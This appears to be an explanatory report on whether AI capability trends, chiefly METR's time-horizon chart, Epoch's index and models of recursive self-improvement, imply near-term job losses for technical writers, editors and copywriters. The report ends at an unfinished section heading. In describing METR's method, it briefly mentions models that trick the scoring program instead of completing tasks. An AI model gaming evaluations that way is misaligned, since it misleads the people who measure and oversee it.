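# Do Current AI Capability Trends Imply Near-Term Effects on Writing and Documentation Jobs?

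## What the question asks

Writing and documentation jobs are occupations whose main product is text. Technical writers produce manuals and help pages, editors revise other people's writing, copywriters produce advertisements, and content writers write to order on almost any topic. A language model is a computer program that has learned patterns from a very large body of text and produces new text on request. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, made such programs familiar to the public, and later models have improved quickly. Many people infer from this improvement that AI will soon change or eliminate these jobs.

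People often discuss the inference from AI capability trends to job effects in terms of timelines. An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of capability or have a stated effect, and a person with "short timelines" expects this within a few years. The phrase doesn't specify the capability or effect, so one speaker may mean a hiring freeze in a documentation department and another a machine more capable than any human. A technical writer wondering whether to retrain needs to know which is meant, because the evidence for the two is very different.

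### Who does the work, and what it consists of

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists nine typical duties for technical writers, who held about 46,400 jobs in 2025. The table sorts these duties by what each mainly produces. The sorting is this report's interpretation, and a working technical writer might classify one or two duties differently.

| Duty | What it mainly produces |
|---|---|
| Determine what users of the documentation need | Knowledge |
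| Study product samples and talk with designers and developers | Knowledge |
| Collect user feedback to improve the content | Knowledge, which then goes into revisions |
| Work with technical staff to make products and instructions easier to use | Some of each, and sometimes a better product |
| Select the medium, such as a manual or a video | A decision that rests on knowing the audience |
| Write or revise supporting content | Text |
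| Edit material that others have prepared | Text |
| Add animation, graphs, illustrations or photographs | Text, in the broad sense of a finished document |
| Standardise content across platforms and media | Text |

Suppose a developer changes an app so that its password reset link expires after ten minutes instead of a day. The help page is now wrong. Correcting it takes one sentence, which a language model can write as easily as a person can once it has been told about the change. The writer's contribution was to find out about the change, by asking the developer or testing the link. If the developer recorded the change somewhere the model can read, the model may find it too, so how much of the writer's work a model can do depends partly on how much the company writes down.

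The longer task list in *Technical Writers*, an entry in the US Department of Labor's occupational database O*NET OnLine, supports the same conclusion. Six of its fifteen tasks involve finding something out: interviewing production and engineering staff, observing production, studying drawings and product samples, reading manufacturers' catalogues, following developments in the field, and conferring with customers and vendors about what a document should cover. Another six involve making part of the document. The remaining three cover record-keeping, distribution and the review of material already in print. Neither list gives the hours writers spend on each task, so we can't use them to work out what share of the job is discovery. One of the fifteen tasks, arranging for typing and duplication, seems to date from the time of typing pools, and the occupation seems to have survived the loss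 of most of that work.

Neighbouring occupations have a different mix of tasks. The Bureau of Labor Statistics groups copywriters and content writers with biographers, novelists, screenwriters and speechwriters under "writers and authors". A content writer who works from a client's brief and a few public web pages uses much less information that a language model couldn't also reach than a biographer who interviews people who knew the subject. An average for the whole category can therefore hide a large change in one kind of writing job. Editors plan content as well as correct it, and their task list at O*NET OnLine includes assigning topics and supervising reporters, which is closer to management than to writing. Reporters, translators and public relations specialists also write a great deal, but the statistics count them as separate occupations and they fall outside the question.

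The terms of employment also affect whether lost work is recorded. Most technical writers work directly for the companies that use their documents, whereas 65% of writers and authors are self-employed. A company that needs fewer manuals may lay off a writer, which leaves a record. A self-employed copywriter who loses a client earns less that month, but there is no layoff to record, and she may go on describing herself as a copywriter for years.

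### Terms

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. The tasks are only a sample of the work a job involves. In a benchmark for technical writing, a system might have to write a set-up guide from a product specification. A high score would be evidence that the system can draft a guide, but not that it would notice if the specification were out of date.

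Exposure is the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could do or speed up. If an occupation has ten tasks and AI could help with six, its exposure is 60%. Exposure does not account for prices, demand or employers' choices, so this figure does not predict that 60% of workers will lose their jobs. Employment in the occupation could shrink or grow.

Automation means that AI does a task without a person, while augmentation means that AI helps a person who still does it. For example, a program automates the writing of software release notes if it drafts them from the developers' records and publishes them. If a writer asks AI for a draft, then corrects and publishes it, AI is augmenting the writer's work. Augmentation can also reduce the number of jobs, even though people still do the task. If five writers with an AI assistant can produce what eight did before, an employer may decide to keep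 only five.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all cognitive work at least as well as skilled people. Forecasters use different thresholds for AGI, so a predicted date means little without the forecaster's definition. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work.

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which directs US federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The order changes no statute, and the new term keeps the old legal definition for now, according to *What's In A Name?* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Arnold & Porter. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarises that definition as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set. It is broad enough that it would include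 a spam filter.

The relabelling has already reached the sources that anyone studying these jobs has to use. The Bureau of Labor Statistics now refers to "Super Intelligence or SI (also known as artificial intelligence or AI)" on its page about writers and authors. The Census Bureau now uses the new term in its questions to businesses about their use of AI, as IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* describes. A statement on a federal page that companies use Super Intelligence for writing therefore means only that they use AI, not that they use machines that outthink the best humans.

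### Three claims under one phrase

"Short timelines" can stand for any of these:

- (a) AI soon changes hiring, pay or headcount in writing and documentation jobs.
- (b) AI soon does the whole of such a job.
- (c) Superintelligence arrives soon.

If (c) is true, then (b) is true as a matter of capability. This follows almost by definition, since a system that far exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work can presumably write a manual and work out what to ask the engineers. Someone could argue that technical writing is one of the exceptions allowed by "nearly", perhaps because the writer sometimes has to handle the product or stand on a factory floor. That would keep a few tasks for human writers, but it is hard to see how it would preserve the occupation.

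But even a superintelligence would not change the headcount of documentation departments until companies adopted it. Its owner would have to be willing to sell it for less than a writer's pay. A company would then have to buy it, give it access to unreleased products and confidential records, and decide who is responsible for an error in a safety instruction. So even a correct date for (c) does not give the date at which writers stop working. The delay could be short, since a very capable system might help with its own installation, but the capability forecast does not show how short.

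The implication does not hold in the other direction, because AI could take over all nine duties of a technical writer at an ordinary professional standard and still be a mediocre mathematician. But claim (b) is more demanding than it sounds. "The whole job" includes the duties in the upper half of the table, which require fairly general abilities, such as noticing that two engineers disagree or guessing what a confused customer was trying to do. A system that did all of that reliably could probably do many other office jobs too, so (b) is closer to AGI than to a very good drafting tool.

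Claim (a) can be true even if the other two are false. Imagine a shop that used to commission fifty product descriptions a month from a copywriter. It now generates all fifty with a chatbot and pays her to repair the worst ten. Her income has fallen, even though AI has not done her whole job and no superintelligent AI exists. Expectations about AI can also reduce work for writers. A manager who believes that AI will write the documentation next year may leave a vacancy unfilled this year, and the applicant who would have filled it is out of work even if the manager is wrong.

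It is too easy for (a) to be true. Any change in hiring would satisfy it, including an increase, which could happen if cheaper drafts led companies to publish more and hire more people to oversee them. To be worth testing, (a) needs a direction, a size and a date, as in "Employment of technical writers will be a fifth lower in 2030 than in 2025" rather than "AI will transform writing."

### The chain from trend to jobs

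The usual argument for the version of (a) in which jobs disappear has five steps, starting with a chart of AI progress and ending with a claim about the labour market.

1. **Measured trend.** AI systems have improved on some measure, such as a benchmark score, at a rate that researchers can estimate. This holds if the measure tracks a real ability. It fails if the systems had already met the test questions during training, or if the test changed along the way so that early and late scores are not comparable.

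2. **Extrapolation.** The improvement continues for as long as the forecast requires. Whatever has been driving it (computing power, data, better methods, and the money to pay for them) has to keep arriving, and has to keep buying progress at something like the old rate. A straight line on a chart is a description of the past. The reason to extend it has to come from somewhere else.

3. **Performance on writing tasks.** Progress on the measure brings progress in the work that writers do. If the measure consists of programming problems, say, then skill at programming has to carry over to explaining. The test conditions also have to resemble the job. A benchmark usually hands the system everything it needs, while a technical writer has to go and get it.

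4. **Fewer hours per document.** Better output has to save working time after somebody has counted the time spent on instructing the system and checking what comes back. A draft that appears in a minute and takes three hours to verify may save nothing. In the survey behind the O*NET OnLine profile, 75% of respondents rated being exact or accurate as "extremely important" in technical writing, so the checking is not a step that most employers can drop.

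5. **Fewer jobs.** Employers have to take the saved hours as a smaller staff. They might take them as more documents instead, or better ones, or shorter weeks.

A hypothetical department shows how link four can hold while the last link fails. The department produces 400 documents a year at 20 hours each, for a total of 8,000 hours, or five writers working 1,600 hours apiece. If AI cuts the time per document to 15 hours, the same 400 documents take 6,000 hours, which is less than four writers' work. But if the company wants about 533 documents at the new, lower cost, it still needs all five writers full time. Link four holds in both cases, and the number of writers needed depends on how much documentation the company wants.

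The argument needs all five links to hold, so it is weaker than any one of them. If each link had an independent 80% chance of holding, all five would hold about a third of the time (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33). The real links are not independent, and most hold to a degree, so this calculation only illustrates how a conclusion can be doubtful even when each step sounds likely.

The warning has a limit, because the chain is only one route to fewer jobs. Claim (a) could come true even with the second link broken. If AI progress stopped tomorrow, employers would still spend years working out what to do with the models they already have. The manager with the unfilled vacancy skipped the third and fourth links. And someone with good data showing that AI has reduced writers' employment needs the trend line only to estimate how much further employment will fall.

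## How capability trends are measured and extrapolated

The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests AI systems. It plots the length of the tasks that AI models can complete against the models' release dates. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes how researchers, engineers and businesspeople share screenshots of it, often suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. But METR measures something much narrower than knowledge work.

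### How METR measures a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced a method that measures a task's difficulty by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length, in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and times them as they attempt each task as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, METR records two hours. If it has no usable timing for a task, it relies on an expert's estimate. The current set, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks, ranging from about a second to more than 20 hours.

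METR then gives the same tasks to an AI model, running it in a program that lets it use tools and work through many steps. The model attempts each task several times, and each attempt passes or fails. Reviewers check suspicious runs in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of completing the task.

Models pass most short tasks and fail most long ones, so METR fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve to the success rate against the logarithm of human time. The formula that METR (2026), in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, gives for the curve simplifies to:

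success rate = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the success rate is one half. Solving for t gives the horizon at any other success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

For an 80% success rate, the term in brackets is 1/4.

The two horizons can be far apart. METR estimates that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, has a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 1 hour 10 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.6. The resulting curve predicts an 81% chance of success on a one-hour task and a 46% chance on a 16-hour task.

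A 12-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people. In a January note on the method's limitations, METR (2026) corrected the misreading that a model with this horizon can work alone for 12 hours. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. They also don't have an even chance of passing every task near their horizon. GPT-5, an OpenAI model, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on an earlier version of the test. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it passed about a third every time, failed about a third every time, and had mixed results on the rest.

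The last step is to fit an exponential trend across models:

H = H₀ × 2^(d / D)

H₀ is the horizon at the start, d is the number of days since then, and D is the doubling time.

### The series and its doubling times

| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |
| GPT-4, later version | November 2023 | 3.6 min | 1.6 to 7.5 min |
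| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min |
| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 01 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 09 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min | 5 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | at least 16 h | |

The values up to Claude Opus 4.5 come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), and they predate a March correction that lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. The interval for Opus 4.6 comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). METR added Mythos Preview to its tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, in May 2026 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

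METR has published three doubling times for this series, depending on where the line starts:

| Start of the trend | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

The trend depends heavily on its start date because the two versions of GPT-4, released eight months apart, have almost the same horizon. Starting the line in 2024 instead of 2023 leaves out this flat stretch, while starting in 2019 adds several more years of slower growth. METR gives a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days for the trend since 2023, but none for the 89-day figure, which rests on fewer models.

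The choice of tasks also affects the estimate. When METR expanded its set from 170 tasks to 228, its estimates for the two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models make the trend line steeper. With the original tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days.

Recent accounts give doubling times between these extremes. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) gives four months, and *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives 3.6 months for METR's latest update.

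### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. By Epoch's figures, the best score rose from about 126 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, in September 2026. Progress on the index sped up in 2024 and has been fairly steady since. In a September 2026 data insight, Epoch put the rate at 14 points a year since September 2024.

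Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites a rule of thumb that five ECI points correspond to roughly one doubling of the 80% time horizon. Fourteen points a year would then be 2.8 doublings, or one every 130 days. An 89-day doubling time would require about 20 points a year, which is faster than Epoch has measured. The index therefore fits a doubling time of about four months better than one of three. This is only a consistency check, because the rule of thumb comes from models that METR had already measured.

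Some skills may not be improving at this pace. Epoch AI looked for acceleration in several measures and found it in three, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics. Computers can check answers in those fields automatically, which makes the fields well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Computers have no comparable way to check whether a help page will make sense to a confused customer.

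The pace also looks different when unreleased models are included. *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, in The Indian Express, summarises the results of METR's 11-week investigation of Anthropic's internal research. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on its own version of the index have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks the internal models rule this out. Naam replies that much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its competitors. Employers can only buy released models, so the public scores are the better guide to what AI can do in a documentation department now, while the internal scores matter more for what that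 department might be able to buy next year.

### A worked extrapolation

Suppose someone wants to estimate when AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person a working month, or 167 hours. The horizon has to grow 13.9-fold from Opus 4.6's 12 hours, which is 3.8 doublings (log₂ 13.9 ≈ 3.8). Multiplying 3.8 by the doubling time and counting forward from February 2026 gives the estimated date.

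The table repeats the calculation starting from two 80% horizons. It assumes they double as fast as the 50% horizon, since METR finds very similar trends at both success rates.

| Starting point | Doublings needed | At 89 days | At 4 months | At 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 at 50%: 12 h | 3.8 | January 2027 | May 2027 | February 2028 |
| Mythos Preview at 80%: 3 h 06 min | 5.8 | August 2027 | February 2028 | April 2029 |
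| Opus 4.6 at 80%: 1 h 10 min | 7.2 | November 2027 | June 2028 | December 2029 |

The dates all come from METR's chart, yet they span almost three years. For Opus 4.6 alone, requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays the date by between ten months and nearly two years. Which success rate to use depends on how serious a failure would be. A 50% rate may be enough for a shop that wants product descriptions, because it can discard half the drafts, but a company that publishes safety instructions would first have to find out which half are wrong.

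Moderate errors in the starting horizon don't change the forecast much. If Opus 4.6's true horizon were six hours instead of 12, the forecast would need one more doubling, which adds between three and six and a half months. The forecast varies more across the full confidence interval. At four months per doubling, a start at 66 hours gives July 2026, which has already passed, and a start at five hours gives October 2027.

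The middle column has fit the evidence best so far. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues that METR published on 20 November 2026, uses a task set that includes much longer tasks. Faisal, relaying a report in The Information, says recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. Going from 12 hours in February to 40 in September is 1.7 doublings in seven months, or one every four months. The 89-day trend would have predicted about 60 hours and the 196-day trend about 25. The comparison is loose, since the tasks have changed and Faisal got the figure second-hand.

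### Weak points in the measurement

The task set behind these figures has few tasks at the lengths that matter most. Of the 228 tasks in Time Horizon 1.1, only 31 take people eight hours or more, and METR has timed people on just five of those. None is longer than 30 hours, so a forecast about month-long tasks extrapolates to more than five times the length of the longest one. The critique *How to game the METR plot* found a similar shortage in the original set, which had only 14 tasks between one and four hours long, the range in which the leading models advanced during 2025.

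With so few long tasks, the choice of statistical method noticeably affects the horizon estimates. Until March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves, which made all of them slightly too flat. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so there is little data beyond its horizon to constrain the curve, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR corrected the mistake, the strongest models' 50% horizons fell and the weakest models' tended to rise.

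METR altered Opus 4.6's results so that the model passed every task under 15 minutes. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A few failures on very easy tasks had been flattening the fitted curve, and removing them made it steeper.

A few tasks can also change the estimate substantially. Most of the tasks are private so that models can't learn the answers in training. Excluding the public ones cuts Opus 4.6's 50% horizon from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because it removes a handful of machine-learning problems that the model does very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on these problems, and METR thinks the high scores are genuine.

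The human task times are also noisy. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of its own estimates within a factor of four. The longest times in a noisy set tend to be overestimates, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 25% to 40%, though METR is very unsure of the figure. METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and got three incompatible values for its horizon, which it did not consider robust.

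Most of the alternative methods that METR tried lower recent 50% horizons, and many raise the 80% horizons. The gap in the table between Opus 4.6's 50% and 80% horizons is therefore probably a little too wide. The estimated pace may also be slightly too fast, because the adjustments for noise affect the 50% horizons of the newest models but barely change those of older models.

Each doubling of the time horizon may not be an equal step. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range between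 late 2023 and early 2025, which probably explains some of the speed-up since 2024. It can't explain all of it, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already past that range at 60 minutes, and the horizon still doubled about every 100 days from there to Opus 4.6.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay from August 2026, extends the problem to every measure of AI capability. None has a unit like the degree Celsius, which represents the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer. The same models can therefore produce an exponential curve on METR's chart and a straight line on Epoch's. Calling progress "exponential" describes its shape on a particular chart and doesn't establish how fast AI is becoming more useful to anyone.

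### Programming tasks and other work

Even a perfect measurement of AI performance on METR's tasks would not directly show how well AI can do a documentation job. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR lists several reasons why an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs. Its tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, whereas most jobs involve other people and results that no program can score. METR's human completion times also reflect people who are new to a project, such as a freelancer on the first day. An experienced employee might do the same task much faster.

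METR's tasks don't require knowledge of the project, so that the test is fair to both people and models. That is reasonable for a benchmark, but much of a technical writer's job is acquiring that knowledge.

METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but at very different levels. It expects time horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude. So it's plausible that AI is improving quickly at writing tasks, but the software chart doesn't show how good it is at them now. Time horizons also fit results on freelance projects poorly. In March 2025, when the best horizon was about an hour, METR noted in its announcement of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) that AI agents (models that carry out tasks in many steps) still couldn't reliably do the work of a remote executive assistant.

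The most detailed figures on real work come from inside OpenAI. The company's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Success also varied widely by type of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs and 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

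Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart is badly misleading about real work. He estimates that AI can handle tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google with an 80% success rate. The task lengths extrapolated from the benchmark are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He adds that the OpenAI figure grew far more slowly from June to October than the forecasts implied.

A rough calculation suggests that Naam is right about reliable work, but that progress has still been fast. Fitting METR's curve to OpenAI's two success rates for each month gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon on the same curves barely moves, from about 13 minutes to 16. Each curve is fitted to only two points, so these numbers could easily be off. If the pattern is real, researchers who can discard failures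 will see rapid improvement, while people who need dependable output will see almost none. Technical writers are closer to the second group because their work has to be accurate.

METR's November update supports the same conclusion. According to Newsroom America, which cites a report in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new tests for AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This second result is more relevant to writing jobs than another doubling on the software tasks would be, because assessing a prose argument is closer to an editor's work than debugging a program is.

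### Whether the trend has to continue

METR chose an exponential because it fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which would climb towards infinity at a fixed date. METR also considered a logistic curve, which rises quickly and then levels off, but rejected it because the data showed no sign of slowing. The early part of a logistic curve looks like an exponential, so, as METR points out, small differences in the data can produce very different estimates of where the curve levels off. The chart therefore can't show whether growth will continue for ten years or level off in two.

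Reinforcement learning accounts for much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, but its use may not keep growing at the same rate. If companies started by spending a small share of their budgets on it, they could increase that spending much faster than their total budgets for a while. Once it takes up a large share, it can only grow as fast as the budgets do. That would be a reason to expect slower progress than there has been since 2024, but not to expect progress to stop.

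People who expect the trend to continue can reply that earlier predictions of a slowdown failed. In November 2024 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that simply making models larger was no longer improving them as much as it had. Press reports described similar slowdowns at Google and Anthropic. *Why AI Progress Is Increasingly Invisible*, published in TIME, recounts the wave of articles that then declared AI had hit a wall. On 20 December OpenAI announced o3, which set new records on several of the hardest benchmarks, and METR later measured its horizon at two hours. Sutskever may have been right about model size, but companies found another way to improve their models, and the trend continued.

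The cautious version of METR's trend, in which time horizons double every 196 days, has also been too slow. Starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes in November 2025, it predicts a horizon of 16 hours in about October 2026. METR measured a horizon of at least 16 hours in a model it tested in March 2026.

This record is a good reason not to forecast a slowdown merely because growth has been fast, but it supports short extrapolations better than long ones. Going from Astra's week to a working month takes about two more doublings, and a trend that has continued past several predictions of its end could well last that long. Extending the same line to the beginning of 2030 takes ten doublings and gives a task that would take one person about 20 years, though METR has never timed a person on anything longer than a few days.

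## What must be added to reach superintelligence

METR's chart can't show whether an AI that can do a task that would take one person 20 years would be a superintelligence. The chart measures tasks by how long they take skilled humans, so it can't include a task that nobody can finish. A system with a 20-year horizon might do the work of a patient, competent programmer very cheaply without ever having an idea that would surprise that programmer.

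Nobody has established what a superintelligence would score on Epoch's index either. Predicting a date for superintelligence from the trend therefore requires assuming that AI will take over AI research, that the improvements it finds will speed up that research enough to keep compounding, and that shortages of computing power, electricity, data or time for experiments won't stop the process.

The argument dates from 1965, when the mathematician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines. He thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. This feedback loop, in which AI speeds up AI research and the resulting better AI speeds it up further, already exists in a weak form, since AI companies use AI to write the code for their next models. In Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*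 (2026), AI leaders claim to have reached the singularity, which the article defines as the moment machines begin to accelerate their own evolution. Even a 1% speed-up would meet that definition, but whether the loop leads anywhere near superintelligence depends on how strong it is.

### The formula for the feedback loop

Most attempts to answer this adapt a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

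dS/dt = R^λ × S^(1−β)

S is the level of software, meaning how much useful AI work a given amount of computing power yields, and R is research effort. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β is above 0 if ideas get harder to find as the software improves.

While people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies can hire. Now suppose AI does all of it on a fixed stock of computers. Software that is twice as efficient lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so R is proportional to S. Putting S in place of R and dividing by S gives the growth rate:

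growth rate of S ∝ S^(λ−β)

Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort. As the software improves, growth speeds up if this ratio is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.

The table works through three cases. In each, λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of software efficiency takes six months.

| | λ/β = 0.75 | λ/β = 1 | λ/β = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
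| Fifth doubling | 10.4 months | 6 months | 3.4 months |
| Tenth doubling | 20.9 months | 6 months | 1.7 months |
| All ten together | 10 years | 5 years | 2 years 11 months |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At a ratio of 0.75, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before. At 1.5, each takes 13% less time, and the equation then implies infinitely many further doublings in the following 12 months. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects this to happen literally. The equation must stop holding before then, and the dispute is over how much the software improves first.

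Even the slowing case brings a thousandfold improvement within a decade, so fast progress is not evidence that the ratio exceeds 1. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches a similar result with a related model, and adds that self-amplification can begin before any acceleration is visible. A chart of capabilities is therefore a poor way to tell whether AI has crossed the threshold.

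One of Ord's two objections to reading too much into the formula is that S measures efficiency. More efficient software gives a company more AI researchers of the same quality, which he calls a "labour explosion", and a very large number of mediocre researchers is not a superintelligence. He grants that this may make the model a lower bound, because the AI could also work on becoming more intelligent. But the equation then leaves out the process that leads to superintelligence.

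Ord's other objection concerns the time it takes to go round the loop once, which he calls the generation time. If a company needs at least three months to train and test a new model, it can produce at most eight generations in two years, however large each improvement is. Growth can still be faster than exponential, but it can't reach infinity at a fixed date unless the generation time also shrinks towards zero. He expects a period of very fast growth to end when developers can't shorten the generation time any further.

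### Estimates of the ratio

The best data on λ/β come from chess. The developers of Stockfish, a free chess program, record how many tests they run and how much each change improves its play. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate a ratio of 0.83, with a standard error of 0.15. This is just below the threshold, and the true value could easily be above it.

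Epoch also looked at computer vision, reinforcement learning and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving software. The median estimate was above 1 in all four, but Epoch had only a single average growth rate for each, and none of the results was statistically significant. Its estimate for the whole US economy is about 0.25, so the returns to effort seem unusually high in software research.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated the ratio of growth in training efficiency to growth in research effort for language models. When they measured research effort by the number of published papers, their central estimate was above 1. They also made an estimate using OpenAI's inputs. OpenAI's spending on computing grew at 1.3 a year in logarithmic terms and its staff at 0.85. With computing given two thirds of the weight, total research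 effort grew at about 1.15. Training efficiency grew at about 1.1, so the ratio was 0.96.

This figure might be too low. OpenAI also benefits from academic research, where staff and computing probably grew more slowly, so the same progress may have come from a smaller increase in effort. But a much larger correction lowers the figure. The historical data cover a period when researchers and computers both multiplied. In an explosion driven by software alone, the number of AI researchers grows rapidly while the computers available for their experiments stay the same. If computing accounts for two thirds of research effort, the ratio falls to a third of its value, from 0.96 to 0.32. Under this assumption, every estimate Ho and Whitfill made falls below 1.

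Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, expects more from the loop. In its paper *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) guess that there is about a 60% chance that software improvements alone would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that they would compress more than ten. These estimates start from the point where AI has taken over AI research, so they don't cover whether or when that will happen. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in its specific numbers.

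At the recent rate, three years of progress adds about 42 points on Epoch's index, roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-6 Astra. Another jump of that size in a single year would be remarkable, but no one yet knows whether it would amount to superintelligence.

### Computing power, data and electricity

The threefold correction assumes that enough extra researchers can always make up for a shortage of computers. If they can't, the shortage limits progress whatever the ratio is. For example, an AI researcher with a thousand ideas but only enough computing to test ten can finish only ten experiments.

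Economists use a parameter called ρ to describe how well one input replaces another. When ρ is negative, the inputs are complements, and an unlimited supply of one can raise output only so far. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that if ρ is −0.2, unlimited superintelligent labour with today's computers would speed up software progress about 30 times (2^5, or 32, if labour and computing start with equal weights). At 30 times today's pace, a year's progress would take 12 days, so even a firm limit could allow enormous change. But nobody has a good estimate of ρ for AI research. Whitfill and the economist Cheryl Wu tried to measure how well labour replaces computing there, but their results were inconclusive.

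Some evidence suggests that computing matters more than the formula allows. In 2024, OpenAI used about 90% of its research computing on experiments and the rest on the training runs that produced its released models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most computing to find and confirm. If so, a company can't make the important discoveries on small models with little computing and then apply them to a large one.

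*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) gives an extreme example of this problem, in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them. Beyond that point, an AI researcher could keep producing better algorithms, but the models would stop improving until somebody built more data centres.

Data could be another limit. Some researchers think most of what is counted as algorithmic progress comes from better training data. Filtering poor text out of the training set helps, but it can't be repeated indefinitely. AI may be able to produce other kinds of data itself, such as practice problems for reinforcement learning, but this works best where a computer can check the answers.

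The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, and revenue from better models pays for more chips. This second feedback loop relaxes the limits on the first, but it is slower because it depends on construction, power grids, and the cooperation of investors and neighbours. Cunningham and colleagues cite The Economist's count of at least 20 American data-centre projects cancelled after local opposition in the first three months of 2026. Extrapolating fast growth in computing therefore means assuming that such opposition stays manageable.

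### How the AI Futures Project gets its dates

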